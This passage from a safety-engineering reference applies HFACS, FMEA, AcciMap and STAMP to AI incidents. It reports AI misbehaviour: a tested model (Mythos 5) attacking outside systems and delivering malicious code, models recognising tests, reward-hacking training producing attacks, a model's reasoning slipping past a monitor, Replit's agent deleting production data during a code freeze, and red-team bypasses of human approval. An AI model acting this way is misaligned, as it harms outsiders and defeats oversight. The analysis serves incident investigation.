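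Amazon disputed the role of AI. In a public reply to the Financial Times in February 2026, it attributed the interruption to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It also described the event as very limited, affecting one service in one region.

Both accounts describe the access as too broad, but they differ on whether the agent's behaviour was also a cause. An engineer with the same access could have caused an outage, as Amazon argues, but this does not show that an engineer would have taken the same step. To settle that, an investigator would need the agent's log and evidence of how people handled similar bugs.

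"User error" is also an incomplete code, because it assigns the unsafe act to an engineer without identifying who allowed one person's role such wide permissions. Amazon said it had since introduced mandatory peer review for production access. That change to company procedure fits a fault in organisational process better than one person's mistake. The fault was either a missing rule or, if the company already required a second approval, permissions that let people or tools bypass it.

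### Other schemes for organisational causes

Two schemes for describing organisational causes were designed for AI or closely related systems. Carl Macrae, a researcher at the University of Nottingham, derived a framework from the public investigation reports on the Tempe crash. It sorts the sources of risk in autonomous systems into five domains: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural.

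Judging only by the domains' names, the AISI incident has causes in at least four of them. The dangerous combination of an open connection, disabled classifiers and a persistent model is structural. The lack of suitable monitoring is organisational, and the model's biased reasoning is technological. AISI's outdated estimate of what models would do is epistemic, meaning it concerns what people knew or wrongly believed. As with HFACS, there is too little evidence to assign a cause to the cultural domain.

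The epistemic domain is the most useful addition. HFACS can record one person's overconfidence, and the Department of Defense version can record an organisation's, but neither has a category for beliefs about a system that were once reasonable but are now out of date. Such beliefs are likely to matter more for AI than for aircraft, because a new model can behave differently from the one people based their judgement on. The framework's main weakness is that it was developed from a single accident.

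Kroll and colleagues started from famous disasters instead and identified six "unlearned lessons" that they also see in AI development.

| Lesson | What goes wrong | Expression in AI | Closest HFACS category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor risk perception | Organisations underestimate risk, for instance by overlooking how parts interact | Developers treat benchmark scores as proof of safety | Organisational process |
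| Incentives | Growth, profit and schedules override safety | Safety reviewers cannot veto a release | Organisational process |
| Permanent rush cultures | People give up safety margins to save time | Companies release products in rapid cycles and let others depend on test versions | Organisational process |
| No bad news | Managers discourage or suppress warnings | Companies sideline research on harms | Organisational climate |
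| Safe components do not imply safe systems | Parts that work correctly interact badly | Developers rely on filters or on certifying the model alone | None |
| Kick the can | Designers push difficult decisions and blame down to operators | A nurse takes the blame for missing a chatbot's dangerous advice | None |

The first three lessons fall largely under one HFACS category, but separating them helps in choosing remedies. An organisation that misjudges a risk needs better information, while one that understands the risk but rewards people for ignoring it needs different rewards. A problem can also move between categories, as it did at Silicon Valley Bank. The bank's risk department found that rising interest rates would lower the value of its bonds, and the bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, losses on those bonds set off the bank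 run that caused it to fail. Kroll and colleagues list the case under "no bad news" because the bank had perceived the risk correctly at first.

The last two lessons have no HFACS equivalent because they concern relationships between parts or people. Kroll and colleagues argue that accidents can happen without any component failing, and object to the Swiss cheese model for treating failures as random. In the AISI test, internet access was enabled and classifiers were disabled, both as intended. "Kick the can" fits less exactly because AISI did not plan to rely on a stranger, but the final defence was a volunteer maintainer's alertness. AISI acknowledged that the margin had been narrow in several cases.

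Unlike either alternative, HFACS has a separate level for supervisors. A coder using one of the alternatives could record a poor culture without asking who approved the particular operation. Several of the six lessons also require evidence about motives. An outsider can see that AISI had not updated its view of the risk, but not whether the delay was due to haste, incentives or a simple oversight. Kroll and colleagues present their list as a high-level, non-exhaustive taxonomy and give no rules for assigning a case to one lesson rather than another.

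They also warn against treating culture as something managers can simply put in place. A company that appoints an official critic may gain little if colleagues regard the criticism as a formality. The same caution applies to the HFACS code for organisational climate. A recommendation under that code would be more useful if it specified who can stop a test or a release, and what happens when they do, than if it only said "improve the safety culture".

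### Do these levels transfer to AI unchanged?

The case for transferring the upper levels unchanged is that organisations fail in familiar ways. Kroll and colleagues reject the idea that AI is so new that it needs entirely new safety methods. The AISI incident partly supports them, because a safety manager from an airline or a chemical plant would recognise an outdated risk judgement and a lack of monitoring without knowing how a language model works.

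The HFACS chain of command does not transfer well to AI incidents, because it depends on a supervisor who can direct the operator. Anthropic trained Mythos 5 and AISI decided how to run it, but neither managed the other's staff. A failure in Anthropic's organisation therefore reached AISI as a property of the model, which AISI would see as a precondition. Each organisation could code the incident accurately and still attribute most of the upper-level failures to the other.

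Experiments can help to separate the developer's contribution to an incident from the deployer's. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated security challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task. Mythos 5 did so in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. The behaviour therefore depends on the model as well as on how permissive the test is. However, the lower rates for newer Anthropic models may not reflect better training, because those models also recognised more often that they were being tested. GPT-6 Astra's rate is hard to interpret because it stated in its reasoning in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

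Anthropic tested the developer's side of the explanation by training a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating or could be made to do so. In simulations, that model attacked systems outside its task and went further than several of the company's publicly available models. Such training can evidently cause this kind of behaviour, but the result does not establish that it caused Mythos 5's behaviour.

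After the incidents, Anthropic asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to adopt certain practices. These include blocking internet access by default, checking that tasks are solvable, stating the limits as instructions and monitoring runs as they happen. In effect, Anthropic took on part of the supervision of its testers. It acknowledged that third-party evaluations were the main gap in its earlier security work. HFACS has no code for a supplier that sets too few conditions on how others use its product.

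Users are the third group with a share of the responsibility. The word "supervisor" suits them least, because a flight supervisor has training, authority and time to plan, which users may lack. Wang and colleagues found that what people could see, stop or undo depended heavily on the agent's configuration, not only on the model. A user who could not stop the agent should not receive the same code as a manager who could have stopped it but did not.

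### Missing safeguards and hindsight

Supervision codes are especially prone to hindsight bias, because after any accident an investigator can name a safeguard that would have stopped it. Experts disagreed about how far this applies to AISI. Scientific American quotes Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, saying "you just don't test without monitoring". Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice", though he also thought it needed purpose-built monitoring. AISI notes that open internet access and disabled classifiers were common in such evaluations, which is evidence against individual carelessness. But a common practice can still be unsafe, for example when a field is slow to notice that its tools have changed.

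A coder can reduce hindsight bias by judging separately whether a safeguard would have worked and whether people had reason to adopt it beforehand. The missing instruction to leave outsiders alone would probably have worked in most runs. When Järviniemi and colleagues supplemented the 16 clarifications with an explicit order not to attack, Mythos 5 continued in only 3 of 25 replays instead of all 25. But AISI had not thought such instructions necessary for models that developers had trained to behave well, and the published accounts mention no earlier warning that they were needed.

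Testers had good reason to adopt monitoring, and Anthropic already watched some high-risk evaluations live, but the effect of monitoring is less certain than it appears in hindsight. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model described its actions as acceptable in its reasoning. AISI's alert came from general network monitoring, which did not depend on a model's reasoning.

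Checking that the task was solvable would have removed one source of pressure on the agent, but it also acted against outsiders in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. The case for network restrictions is the strongest because they could have let agents download tools while preventing them from posting to a real project, and AISI already used fine-grained controls in all its other evaluations. AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

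An investigator could therefore require evidence from before the accident, such as a written standard, a warning or use of the same safeguard elsewhere, for every code that rests on a missing safeguard. Under that rule, the unrestricted connection would still count as a supervisory failure, but the missing instruction would appear only among the recommendations.

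## Failure mode and effects analysis for learned systems

Engineers do a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) while designing a product or process, so it can show an investigator what people foresaw before an accident. They record possible failures, the harm that might follow, and the safeguards already in place. If a company's FMEA lists a danger that later caused an accident, the company knew about it. If the danger is missing, the investigator can ask whether a competent team would have listed it.

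Analysts use HFACS to trace an accident back to its causes. In an FMEA, they start from a part or step and work out what harm its failure could cause. They can also turn the resulting list of failures into codes for classifying incidents.

### The procedure

An FMEA usually has seven steps:

1. The team divides the system into parts, or the process into steps, and states what each should do.
2. For each part or step, it lists the failure modes, meaning the specific ways in which that part or step could fail to do its job.
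3. It traces the effects of each failure mode and rates their severity from 1 to 10.
4. It identifies the causes and rates how often the failure is likely to occur, again from 1 to 10.
5. It lists the existing controls and rates how hard the failure would be to detect. A 10 means that the controls would almost certainly miss it.
6. It multiplies the three ratings to get the risk priority number, which runs from 1 to 1,000, and ranks the failure modes.
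7. It acts on the highest-ranked failures and then rates them again.

The direction of the detection scale is easy to get wrong. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani et al., 2022) gives a scale that runs from least to most likely to be detected, which would rank well-hidden failures lower. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani et al., 2023) reverses the scale.

Engineers can apply FMEA to the parts of a product or to the steps of a process. The process version usually suits a learned system better, because a model's parameters do not have separate functions that an analyst could list.

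### A worked example

*Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) divides machine learning into eleven steps. The first five are requesting, collecting, ingesting, validating and preprocessing data. The other six are training, tuning, analysing, deploying and validating the model, then analysing feedback from its use. The paper comes from Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company, and TÜV Rheinland, a testing and certification company.

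The example below applies six of these steps to an imaginary model that detects pedestrians for an automated car. The ratings are invented.

| Step | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect data | Too few night images of people with bicycles | Collection cars drove mostly by day | The car may hit such a person | 10 | 4 | 6 | 240 |
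| Validate data | Camera and lidar records do not line up | The sensors' clocks drifted apart | The model misjudges distances | 8 | 3 | 4 | 96 |
| Train model | The model fits its training images too closely | The images varied too little | It misses more people on new roads | 8 | 5 | 3 | 120 |
| Validate model | The test images resemble the training images | The team took both sets from the same drives | The team releases a worse model than it believes | 9 | 4 | 8 | 288 |
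| Deploy model | The team cannot restore the previous version | Nobody built a way to do so | A faulty version stays on the road longer | 7 | 2 | 2 | 28 |
| Analyse feedback | Nobody notices that accuracy is falling | The team does not monitor for changed conditions | Detection gets worse through the winter | 8 | 5 | 7 | 280 |

The team starts with the test images, which have the highest score. It records new test drives in other cities, which lowers the occurrence rating from 4 to 1. It also adds an automatic check for overlap between the two sets, which lowers the detection rating from 8 to 3. The new score is 9 × 1 × 3 = 27, and the team moves on to monitoring.

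The severity rating stays at 9 because the failure would do just as much harm if it still happened. To lower the rating, the team would have to change something outside the model, for example by limiting the car's speed or adding an independent braking system like the Volvo one that Uber disabled.

The table rates each failure separately, but failures can make each other worse. If the test images come from the same daytime drives as the training images, the tests cannot reveal that the model performs badly at night. A careful team would therefore give the first row a higher detection rating until it had fixed the failure in the fourth. The procedure has no step that would reveal this connection if the team missed it. OpenAI's tests of its GPT-4o update had a similar weakness, because each change looked beneficial when tested alone.

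### Flaws in the risk priority number

Suppose one failure could kill someone (severity 10) but rarely occurs (occurrence 2), and existing controls have a moderate chance of catching it (detection 5). A second failure causes a modest loss of service (severity 4), occurs fairly often (occurrence 5) and is equally hard to detect (detection 5). Multiplying the ratings gives 100 for both (10 × 2 × 5 and 4 × 5 × 5), so the potentially fatal failure gets the same priority as the modest loss of service.

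Twelve combinations of the three ratings give a score of 100, with severities ranging from 1 to 10. The product of the ratings has no clear meaning because they are ranks rather than quantities. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but it isn't twice as bad in any measurable sense.

A fixed threshold makes the problem worse. *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to pretreatment phases* (Broggi, Cantone and colleagues, 2013), a study of radiotherapy planning, set 125 as the upper limit for risks of little concern. Both failures above would fall below that limit.

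The same distortion appears in *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment*, a 2019 FMEA of software that plans radiotherapy. In one of its rankings, a physician's failure to review the plan comprehensively has the maximum ratings for severity and difficulty of detection (10 each), but it scores 300 because it occurs rarely (3). Two errors in positioning the machine's beam-shaping parts have a severity of only 7, but each scores 420 because it occurs often (10) and is fairly hard to detect (6).

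The car industry responded by replacing the product of the ratings with a lookup table. In 2019, the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) and its German counterpart, the VDA, published a joint handbook that assigns each combination of ratings a high, medium or low action priority, as Reliamag's *How to Perform FMEA* explains. The table gives most weight to severity. The potentially fatal failure described above has medium priority, so the team should act or explain why its current controls are adequate. The loss of service has low priority.

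Kornek and Bert (2024), in *Process failure mode and effects analysis for external beam radiotherapy*, adapted action priority to the different rating scales that hospitals use by replacing its table with a weighted sum. With invented weights of 3 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 1 for detection, the two failures would score 39 and 27 instead of tying at 100.

Both methods correct the arithmetic, but the team still chooses the ratings by judgement. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reviews attempts to make ratings less subjective, including models that predict them from historical and operational data. Such models are least useful for a new kind of AI system, which has little of this data.

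### How often does a model fail?

Developers can rate occurrence for a learned system from the error rates they already measure, but the rating may not distinguish between models with very different error rates. Quality Digest recommends using validation data, so a medical model with 94 per cent accuracy has a failure rate of about 6 per cent. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) uses a scale that rates failures as unlikely below 0.01 per cent and inevitable above 5 per cent. On that scale, a model that is right 94 per cent of the time gets the same rating, the worst possible, as one that is right half the time.

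The error rate on validation data differs from the rate of harmful failures, because many errors do no harm and conditions in use may differ from those in the test. A model's errors also tend to cluster. A pedestrian detector may perform well overall but miss nearly everyone seen in one unusual combination of clothing and lighting, so its failure rate depends on how often that combination occurs on the road.

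A shortage of data makes FMEA difficult to apply to AI agents. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* noted in August 2025 that little information existed on how agents fail in real use. Wang and colleagues have since examined 695 incidents, but calculating an incident rate also requires knowing how many tasks agents completed without trouble.

Detection ratings are often guesses about how well people will check a model's work. Researchers can test these guesses by planting errors for reviewers to find. *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* (2026) tests human review of fully automated radiotherapy plans this way. Such tests matter because, according to the study, user error remains a major failure mode even when most of the work is automated.

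All three ratings apply to a particular version of a model. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable with earlier models and was slow to revisit that judgement. A team that does not revisit its FMEA when the model changes can make the same mistake.

### Early adaptations: audits, fairness and image generators

The first detailed proposals for applying FMEA to AI concerned social harms as much as physical ones. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji et al., 2020) made FMEA part of an internal audit with five stages: scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. Auditors begin the FMEA during mapping and use its ranking to decide what to test. They then test the system with inputs designed to provoke the listed failures, update the FMEA with the results and complete the risk analysis during reflection.

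The paper illustrates the audit with two invented clients. One wants a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. The FMEA shows that this seemingly harmless booth could exclude autistic people and people from cultures with different norms about smiling. The remedies include using more varied training data and making the feature optional. The other client wants software that screens for child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family, and a missed case could leave a child injured or dead. The auditors might recommend cancelling that project.

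These examples show how an audit would proceed, but they cannot show that it prevents harm. The method of estimating likelihood is also questionable because it relies partly on how often failures occur in tests. Testers choose inputs likely to cause failures, so the rate in ordinary use may be very different. Raji and colleagues themselves warn that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they audit.

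Li and Chignell's *FMEA-AI* (2022) adapts the ratings to fairness. The analyst lists the user groups and rates the likelihood and severity of failures that affect them unequally. Li and Chignell define fairness as the proportional satisfaction of claims, meaning that people should receive a benefit in proportion to the strength of their claim to it.

Average accuracy can hide failures concentrated in one group of users. Suppose a model works for 95 per cent of people in a group that makes up 90 per cent of its users, and for 85 per cent of everyone else. It works for 94 per cent of users overall, but fails three times as often for the smaller group. Giving each group its own row in the FMEA would show this difference, which a standard FMEA with one row for "wrong output" would hide.

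In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani and colleagues applied FMEA and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method based on STAMP, to text-to-image systems. They interviewed experts on these systems, held workshops with artists and chose three parts of the development pipeline to analyse. The lead author carried out the analyses, and three co-authors commented on them.

FMEA produced a list of failure modes with risk priority numbers. STPA, which does not rate likelihood, produced a list of unsafe control actions and the safety requirements that would prevent them. Each analysis took 10 to 12 hours, so applying both methods to all three parts would take 60 to 72 hours. A large company can spare that time, but a team that updates its model every few weeks might struggle to repeat the analyses for each update.

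### Templates from the vehicle industry

Schmitt and colleagues' eleven-step method includes a template already filled in with typical failures, causes and remedies. The method addresses a gap in official guidance, because ISO TR 5469, a technical report from the International Organization for Standardization, recommends a process-level FMEA for machine learning but gives little detail on how to do one.

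The template prompts teams to consider easily overlooked failures, such as a test set derived from the training data. It also recommends against letting a deployed model continue to learn, because the new behaviour would not be validated. Some of its other remedies fit poorly. For example, its remedy for choosing an unsuitable algorithm is to tune the algorithm's settings, which may not make the algorithm suitable.

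The paper is also inconsistent about what counts as a failure. Its description of the method lists poor handling of missing values as a potential failure, but its template lists it as a cause of "insufficient data preprocessing". Either classification can be right, because a failure at one step often causes a failure at the next, but two teams that classify the same problem differently will produce lists that are hard to compare.

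Schmitt and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that they still needed a proof of concept. Their follow-up paper, *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), reports applications to autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots. It adds an initial step for defining the problem and analysing hazards in the whole system, and another for constructing the correct answers or reward signals that the model learns from. The second addition matters for language models because the original pipeline had no separate step that covered a reward favouring agreeable answers. OpenAI thought such a reward had contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy.

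The 2026 paper also introduces severity, occurrence and detection criteria specific to machine learning, because teams had found the traditional ones ambiguous. It describes the method as proven. Applying the template can show that it is usable, but only a comparison with teams that did not use it could show that it leads to safer models.

### Automated contouring in a radiotherapy clinic

Before radiotherapy, someone must outline the tumour and nearby organs on a scan so that the beam hits the tumour and avoids the organs. This task is called contouring, and AI software can now do it. *Utilizing process mining in quality management* (2025) describes how a clinic assessed such software before introducing it. The team divided the work into four steps: starting the software, selecting a template for the case, reviewing and approving the contours, and exporting them to the treatment planning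 system. It published scores for four failure modes.

| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect outline of an organ | 4 | 3 | 2 | 24 | Algorithm limitations, poor image quality |
| Misinterpreted image artefact | 4 | 2 | 3 | 24 | Metal implants, patient movement, algorithm errors |
| Software integration error | 3 | 2 | 4 | 24 | Data transfer or compatibility problems |
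| No validation for a particular disease site | 3 | 1 | 3 | 9 | Too little testing on varied patients |

Three different problems tie at 24, so the product of the ratings doesn't help the clinic choose between remedies, but the individual ratings do. Incorrect outlines are the most frequent of the three but the easiest to notice, so careful review by a clinician should catch many of them. Integration errors are the hardest to notice, and an automatic comparison of the files before and after export would probably work better than clinician review.

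The clinic responded with two checklists, which makes sense for a hospital that buys software and cannot retrain the model. But for the developer, "algorithm limitations" is about as uninformative as the HFACS code "technological environment". The developer cannot tell from it whether the model needs different training data, a better way of handling metal implants or a warning when it is uncertain.

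Other clinics have reported lower scores after making changes. According to the review *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, adding automatic quality checks to a planning tool reduced its highest and average risk scores. These lower scores are the raters' forecasts. To find out whether patients are safer, a clinic would have to compare how many errors reach treatment before and after the change.

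### Sorting alerts from a running system

FMEA is normally a design method, but *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of it to sort alerts from a system already in operation. The test system examined financial documents for an audit and had two known faults in how its parts were connected. Automatic monitors produced 10,453 findings over 220 runs. The triage rules sent 243 of these to people because they were rated critical and left the other 10,210 to automated tracking.

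The workload fell by a factor of 43, but 220 of the 243 critical findings came from a mistake in the test simulator. The simulator had counted hidden files as documents, so it expected 20 documents where there were 10. The other 23 findings pointed to variable behaviour in the system itself.

The system treated every document as an invoice, and this one serious fault produced 10,057 of the findings left to automated tracking. Each finding was rated marginal, and the experiment sorted findings by severity alone, although the full method also considers probability and exposure. A standard FMEA would have given a fault that appears in every run the highest occurrence rating.

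Boston and colleagues argue that the monitors were still useful because they exposed the faults that engineers should repair first. However, the monitors could not distinguish runs with deliberately planted errors from clean ones, because the invoice fault affected both. So although people had fewer alerts to read, they were not necessarily seeing the most important problems.

### From a list of possible failures to incident codes

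To use an FMEA's list for coding incidents, an analyst has to turn statements about what could happen into questions about what did happen.

| FMEA entry | Before an incident | After an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | How could this step fail? | Which failure does the evidence support? |
| Effect | What harm could follow? | What harm followed? |
| Cause | What might lead to the failure? | Which causes can the investigator show? |
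| Severity | How bad could it be? | How bad was it, and could it easily have been worse? |
| Occurrence | How often is it likely? | How many similar incidents are there, and out of how many uses? |
| Detection | Would the controls catch it? | Who or what noticed the failure, and how soon? |

Microsoft's catalogue *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) lists 17 failure modes. Eleven are intentional, meaning that an attacker causes them, for example by contaminating the training data. The other six are unintended, such as reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without achieving the real goal. Microsoft's security staff then began using a matching severity guide to sort reports of new weaknesses. The catalogue is also available as a set of tags for MISP, a platform for sharing information about threats, so that organisations can label incidents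 in the same way.

Within weeks, the safety engineer Ganesh Pai (2019) criticised the catalogue in *Failure Modes in ML*, pointing out that some entries are failures of a model, while others are failures in developing it that would cause the first kind. For example, "distributional shift" means that a model cannot adapt to conditions unlike those in which its developers tested it, and "incomplete testing" means that nobody tested it under realistic conditions. One incident could easily involve both, so if a database allows only one code per incident, its totals will depend on whether coders record the failure or its cause.

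Separate fields would solve this. Med Device Online's *You Can't CAPA What You Can't Classify* (2026), a column by Kayla Britt, proposes one field for the type of error and another for the component where it began. In her example, a language model cites an outdated procedure in a draft report. The company labels the error a hallucination and examines the model, but the fault is in the document index, which still includes the old procedure. With two fields, the coder would record outdated information as the error and document retrieval as its origin, and the company would know to repair the index.

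### Microsoft's catalogue for agents

Microsoft published a separate catalogue for AI agents, *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, in April 2025. Bryan, Severi and colleagues call it an FMEA of current and expected agents. They interviewed outside developers, tested existing systems and reviewed designs, and identified 27 failure modes, 16 concerning security and 11 concerning safety. Each has a description and an example, but no ratings for severity, occurrence or detection. A company would have to add ratings for its own system to complete the FMEA.

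In two of the examples, an agent deletes data. One agent's job is to add entries to a database, and it deletes existing entries when space runs out. A user asks the other to "get rid of" a record, and it deletes the whole table. Three months later, Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's production data during a code freeze, so that incident is a good test of whether the catalogue works as a set of codes. The assignments below are original to this reference.

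| Failure mode | Fit with the Replit deletion |
|---|---|
| Insufficient isolation | Good, because an agent working in development could reach live data |
| Excessive agency | Partial, because the agent went beyond what the user expected, but the user had given it a clear limit |
| Prioritisation leading to user safety issues | Unknown without evidence that the agent put its task ahead of the existing data |
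| Misinterpretation of instructions | Unknown without a log showing how the agent handled the freeze |
| Incorrect permissions | Poor, because the definition involves an attacker who exploits the permissions |

The best-supported code concerns the connection to live data, which Replit could and did change. The catalogue predicted the general danger well, but the last row shows that its definition of excessive permissions is too narrow. Because the definition requires an attacker, a coder who followed it strictly would have to leave out excessive permissions as a cause of the Kiro outage, which involved no attacker.

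Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) compared the taxonomy's first version with a year of evidence from the company's red team, which attacks Microsoft's own systems to find weaknesses. The evidence confirmed some predictions and contradicted others. Testers exploited bypasses of human approval more consistently than any other failure. Microsoft added seven categories, including compromised third-party components, attacks hidden in what an agent sees on screen, and early material in a session that biases later steps.

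An FMEA needs this kind of revision, but red-team findings show what a skilled attacker can achieve rather than what most often goes wrong in ordinary use. The new categories therefore concern security far more than accidents. They also make incidents harder to compare over time, because an incident coded as agent compromise in 2025 might be coded as goal hijacking under the 2026 version. Analysts would need to record which version they used and recode older incidents before comparing totals.

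Another catalogue, *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025), sorts 15 failure modes by whether they arise in the model's reasoning, its input or the surrounding system. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) includes severity ratings but states that they are its authors' judgements, not validated risk scores. Those ratings already account for how easily a failure can be detected, so a team that copied them into an FMEA and then added a detection rating would count detection twice.

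### Failure-mode codes and HFACS codes

The Tempe crash shows what each kind of code adds. The failure modes in this table are written for the comparison and do not come from a published catalogue.

| Cause | Failure-mode code | HFACS code |
|---|---|---|
| The software discarded an object's tracking history | Path prediction loses evidence of movement | Technological environment |
| The software held back braking for one second | Emergency braking starts too late | Technological environment |
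| The operator was watching her phone | Human monitor does not take over | Skill-based error and routine violation |
| Uber replaced two operators with one | Weaker backup for a missed hazard | Planned inappropriate operations |
| Uber caught 18 operators using phones but did not start regular checks | None, unless the analysis covers supervision | Failure to correct a known problem |

Unlike the HFACS codes, the failure-mode codes separate the two software faults, and each code identifies the function engineers need to repair. In the third row, the failure-mode code records only that the human backup did not work, and would be the same if the operator had fainted. The HFACS codes for that row record inattention and a broken rule.

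HFACS also records what people in charge knew and allowed. A process FMEA can include supervision as a step, with "nobody reviews the recordings" as a failure mode, but FMEA has no standard way to distinguish a manager who was unaware of a problem from one who knew and did nothing. An incident database could store both an FMEA code and an HFACS code for each cause, so that an engineer could search by function and a safety manager by organisational level.

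### Harm without a broken component

The main objection to FMEA is that harm can occur even when every component works as its designers intended. Siva Kumar and colleagues define unintended failures as cases in which a system produces "a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". Britt makes a similar point about language models, which can assemble a wrong answer from parts that all behaved normally. In the Tempe crash, the one-second braking delay worked exactly as Uber's engineers had designed it. An analyst who listed only broken parts would have missed the delay. STAMP was designed partly to explain such accidents.

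Defenders of FMEA can reply that an analysis may start from the steps in a process, or from what the system should do, instead of from its parts. In a process FMEA, the choice to use a braking delay is a step that can go wrong. *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems* (2024) proposes a set of failure modes for functions in systems with embedded AI and tests it on an autonomous driving feature. If the function is "brake for a person in the car's path", the failure modes include braking too late, too gently or not at all. Uber's delay would count as braking too late, and its rule against hard braking to soften an impact would count as braking too gently, even though neither was a malfunction.

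Safety analysis in the car industry already covers more than malfunctions. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW considered performance limits and incomplete specifications, as well as hardware and software faults, before releasing an automated driving system. A December 2025 volume of methods from the German industry association, the VDA, presents FMEA alongside STPA and an ISO standard on hazards that arise without a malfunction.

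Analysing functions works only if the team describes them correctly. If the stated function of Uber's software had been "predict the paths of pedestrians at crosswalks", the software would have performed it and the team would have found nothing wrong. A team that includes test drivers is more likely to notice that the description leaves out pedestrians outside crosswalks, because Uber's operators routinely encountered them.

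The problem is harder for a general-purpose agent, whose function is to do whatever a user asks, because nobody can list every way it might fail. A team can instead list a few outcomes that the agent must never cause, such as changing live data during a freeze, and work out what would prevent each one. The team is then looking for the controls that keep the whole system safe, rather than for failures in individual steps, and that is how a STAMP analysis begins.

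## AcciMap, STAMP and causes outside a single organisation

The controls that keep a system safe often belong to several organisations. In the Tempe crash, Uber ran the test, Volvo had built the car and its emergency braking, and Arizona decided what testers had to submit. No standards body had set rules for testing automated cars on public roads. Four-level HFACS covers only Uber, so a coder can record that Uber switched off Volvo's emergency braking, but not that Volvo allowed it or that companies were competing to release the first fully autonomous car.

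### A fifth level for outside factors

The simplest way to include causes outside a single organisation is to add a level to HFACS. Reinach and Viale (2006, *Application of a human error framework to conduct train accident/incident investigations*) did this to investigate six accidents and incidents in US rail yards, where railways had recently introduced remote-controlled locomotives. According to Luo, Liu and Qiu (2022, *The Influence of Human-Organizational Factors on Falling Accidents From Historical Text Data*), the fifth level, "outside factors", has two categories, regulatory oversight and "other".

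Other industries also added a fifth level, but they put different factors in it. Among the versions Luo and colleagues list, a shipping scheme includes legislation gaps, administrative oversights and design flaws, while a construction scheme includes political, regulatory, market and social influences. One scheme for the chemical industry uses its fifth level for failures in the emergency response, which may occur entirely within the company. An analyst therefore can't compare fifth-level counts across industries without checking what each scheme includes at that level.

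For the Tempe crash, "regulatory oversight" would cover Arizona's failure to ask for a safety plan. Volvo's consent and the missing standards would both come under "other", so a reader would learn very little about either. The level also reduces each outside organisation to a code or two, although a supplier has its own supervisors, budgets and culture. A list of outside factors also doesn't show how any of them affected a decision inside the company.

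### How to draw an AcciMap

An AcciMap shows those connections as arrows. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen introduced the method in 1997, using the example of a tanker lorry that crashed and spilled oil into a reservoir. He held that people at every level of society influence safety, and that accidents usually grow out of normal variations in behaviour rather than exceptional ones.

The standard diagram has six levels, from top to bottom: (1) government, (2) regulators and associations, (3) company management and local government, (4) technical and operational management, (5) the activities of the people and machines involved, and (6) equipment and surroundings. The analyst begins with an Actor Map, which places every person, organisation and relevant object at its level. The analyst then identifies what each actor did, or failed to do, that influenced the accident. Each act or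 omission goes in a box, and arrows show which ones influenced others. Finally, the analyst looks for a remedy at each level.

Stanton, whose HFACS coding of the Tempe crash appears earlier, also drew an AcciMap of it, adding levels for national committees and international bodies. The map has 19 actors and, by his count, 39 decisions, actions and events. One line of causes starts in California, where Uber refused to apply for test permits because its cars had a driver on board. California revoked the cars' registrations, Arizona's governor encouraged Uber to test there instead, and Uber moved its programme. Another line concerns the road, whose paved median lay on a direct route to a homeless shelter.

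The AcciMap led to 21 possible recommendations, several of which nobody would derive from the HFACS table. They include requiring permits for road tests, writing standards for them, and fencing off medians that look like crossings. Some of the AcciMap's 39 boxes are neutral steps, such as switching the car to self-driving mode, so it did not necessarily find three times as many failures as the 12 in the HFACS coding.

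*Actor Map and AcciMap* (Stanton and Salmon, 2020) describes the wider influences as necessary for the collision to occur, but that is hard to establish. If Uber had obtained permits and stayed in California, the same software and a lone operator might have killed someone there. Each arrow in the diagram is the analyst's claim about cause and effect, and a well-documented link looks the same as a guess. For example, the text says only that hopes of economic growth may have motivated the governor, but the diagram shows them in a box like any other. Marking each arrow as established or inferred would help readers judge the evidence for it.

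### From control structure to missing feedback

STAMP, developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, starts from safety constraints, which are conditions that a system must maintain, such as "the car must not hit a person in its path". An accident occurs when the system fails to enforce a constraint. Investigators use CAST, a method based on STAMP, to find out why it failed.

The basic unit of STAMP is a control loop. A controller acts on a process, receives feedback about it and uses a model of the process to decide what to do. The controller may be software, a driver, a manager or a regulator. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) lists four things a controller needs: a goal that includes the safety constraints, a way to affect the process, a way to observe it, and a model of how it behaves. When the model doesn't match the process, the controller may take an unsafe action,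 omit a necessary one, act at the wrong time, or stop too soon or too late.

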